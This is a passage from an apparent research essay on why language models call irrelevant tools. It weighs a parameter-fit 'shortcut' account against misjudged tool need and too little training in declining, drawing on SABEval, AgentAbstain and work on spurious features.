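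To test this explanation, the researchers trained models to favour correct answers reached with few tool calls over correct answers reached with many. In Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by about 1 point. In ReTool-32B, a model trained to solve problems with Python, calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This is weak evidence that the models got better at distinguishing questions they could answer without a tool from those they couldn't. The training directly favoured fewer calls, so a general drop in calls, whether or not they were needed, could produce much the same result.

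In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues separate need from usefulness. A model needs a tool if its answer without one falls below a set standard, and the tool's usefulness is the score with it minus the score without it. GPT-OSS-120B needed a tool to describe 350 of 500 people and things. Web search improved 154 of those 350 descriptions and made 48 of the other 150 worse.

Two of the models searched too rarely and one searched too often. Searching would have helped GPT-OSS-120B with 61% of the descriptions, but it searched for only 30%. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched, although searching would have helped it with 51%. Qwen3-30B-IT searched for 95%, although searching would have helped it with only 60%. A simple bias towards calling tools would not produce this pattern.

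If models make wrong calls because they misjudge whether they need a tool, how often they do so should depend on how well they could answer the request without one. The shortcut account predicts that this ability won't matter when parameter fit and relevance are held constant. SABEval could test this, because a model may already know a famous athlete's profile but can't know which games are on sale today without a tool.

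However, need alone can't explain the difference between random and sibling tools, because need depends on the request, not the tool. A mistaken estimate of the tool's usefulness could explain the difference. But a model that overestimates how much a Nintendo Switch tool will help with a PlayStation question has misjudged the tool's relevance, and parameter fit may be the reason.

Usefulness also seems to be harder to predict than need. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' hidden states to predict each. For most models, the classifier for need was more accurate than the model's own report, but the classifier for usefulness brought little improvement. Irrelevant tools may not pose the same difficulty, because the usefulness of a web search depends on what it returns, whereas the Switch tool's definition already shows that it does not cover PlayStation.

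### Too little practice in declining

Models might call unsuitable tools because their training rarely rewards declining. *AgentAbstain* provides the broadest evidence that models struggle to decline. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the model should complete and one it should decline or ask about. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the versions they should complete and 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at declining (79.0%) than at completing tasks (76.5%).

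Within each model, success at completing the task in one version of a pair did not predict success at declining in the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. The researchers reasonably conclude that training should treat restraint as a separate objective, but they did not train any models to test this. Other evidence comes from *When2Call*, which found few examples of declining in public training sets for tool use.

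A lack of practice would explain failures unrelated to parameters. Agents did worst when sources of information conflicted, handling both versions correctly in 28% of pairs. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent carried on after receiving the relevant warning in a tool's output. Agents did best, at 67%, when they lacked a necessary tool, which is the category closest to SABEval.

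Models decline random tools almost perfectly, which a general lack of practice in declining does not explain. They may instead lack practice in declining tools whose parameters fit, which would also leave the correlation between fit and calling intact. The two explanations then differ mainly in which refusals should help.

Suppose a training set contains 900 correct calls, all with fitting parameters, and has room for 100 refusals. If the refusals all involve unrelated tools whose parameters do not fit, the parameter rule is right in all 1,000 cases, and the model can learn them without checking relevance. If they all involve sibling tools, the parameter rule is wrong in 100 cases, and only relevance separates those cases from the correct calls. If only the amount of practice in declining matters, both sets should reduce errors on SABEval about equally. If the shortcut account is right, the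 set with sibling tools should help much more. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning can't distinguish these explanations because SABEval contains only sibling tools, so the model got practice in declining at the same time as the correlation between fitting parameters and correct calls was broken.

### A condition that is necessary but not sufficient

The shortcut account also faces a conceptual objection. A correct tool call usually requires the parameters to fit, so parameter fit is a relevant feature, unlike the background in a photograph of a bird.

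Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these two kinds of feature with two probabilities:

- necessity: among examples that have the feature and the label, the probability that the label would change if the feature were different;
- sufficiency: among examples that have neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

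A director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing it leaves the sentiment unchanged. The word "not" in a contradiction is high on necessity, because deleting it usually changes the label, but low on sufficiency, because many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its sufficiency. They admit that this definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any feature in language.

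Parameter fit resembles the word "not" in having high necessity, because changing it usually changes what the model should do. Suppose a model correctly calls a PlayStation tool. If the request had left out the game's title, the model should have asked for it. If the tool had lacked a region parameter, it might not have been able to check the Canadian store, in which case the model should have declined. Necessity is still below 1, because a call can be right when only an optional detail is missing.

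Suppose that in 100 cases the parameters do not fit and the model should not call the tool. In 20 of them, the tool is relevant but the request is missing a detail, and in the other 80 the tool is irrelevant. Making the parameters fit would make a call correct only in those 20 cases, so the estimated sufficiency is 0.2 and the spuriousness is 0.8.

The intended rule is to call a tool only if it is relevant and the request supplies the values it requires. The shortcut uses only the second condition. This works almost as well as the full rule on training data with few irrelevant tools whose parameters the request can fill.

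To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, researchers can change the feature and expect the same answer. Changing a necessary feature often changes the right answer too, so they have to keep the feature and change something else. Joshi and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on what else is changed. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs where high word overlap misleads, but on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI itself. HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI. An error rate on SABEval may likewise depend partly on how hard it is to tell the sibling tools apart.

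The parameter edits in SABEval avoid this problem because the tool is irrelevant throughout. Parameter fit should affect the decision to call a tool only when the tool is relevant.

The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from a model's internal representation, accuracy fell sharply on the rarer examples. Removing information about exclamation marks, which they had artificially linked to a label, did little harm. Erasing parameter fit from a model could similarly make it worse at noticing missing values. A good remedy should instead make the model rely more on relevance. If a probe could still detect parameter fit in the corrected model, that would not mean the model still used the shortcut.

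### When a correlation counts as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious, because the surrounding text can always change what the feature means. No single word should make one label more likely than another. For tool calls, this would mean that half of all tools with fitting parameters must be ones the model should not call, which is unlikely to be true of real requests.

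*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small artificial language to show that a word can predict a review's sentiment without affecting it. Suppose the reviews are about pizza or sushi, and 90% of the pizza reviews are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would still not change its sentiment. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it.

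Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness without knowledge of the task. In his example, neither the statistical nor the causal test gives a reason to treat the negation differently from the adjective, since the sentiment depends on both. Tool calls are closely parallel, because a correct call depends on both relevance and parameter fit. The parameter rule is a shortcut because it leaves out a condition the task requires, and recognising this takes knowledge of what the tools do.

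### Whether "shortcut" is only a label

Critics could say, with some justification, that "shortcut" is just a name for any rule that researchers dislike. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) note that researchers often use "spurious correlations" without a clear or consistent definition. Some mean patterns left by the people who labelled the data, and others mean any feature that works for certain examples but not in general. Joshi and colleagues add that the term often covers whatever domain experts think a model should not use.

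The intended rule for tool calls is less arbitrary than a preference for shape over texture, because the user's goal provides a standard. A Switch tool can't answer a PlayStation question, whatever the developer prefers. A developer might still accept a cheap, harmless lookup if the model's reply made clear that the result did not answer the question, though SABEval would count the call as an error. Few developers would accept a wrong call to a tool that transfers money. Such choices affect which calls count as errors, but not whether parameter fit causes those calls.

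The shortcut account also makes predictions that could fail, so it is more than a label. It would have been wrong about these models if changing a parameter had left the rate of wrong calls unchanged. It also predicts that models trained on more examples of refusing tools with fitting parameters should make fewer attribute-matching errors, other things being equal. Finally, the bias should emerge or grow during the training stage whose data contain the correlation, which researchers could check by testing saved versions of a model from different points in its training.

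Building on the tag experiment, researchers could test the link to training data directly. They could train copies of one model on the same number of calls and refusals, varying only the share of refusals that involve sibling tools. If the bias shrank as that share rose, the correlation in the data would be at least part of the cause. If the bias stayed the same, shortcut learning from those data would not explain the models' attribute-matching errors.
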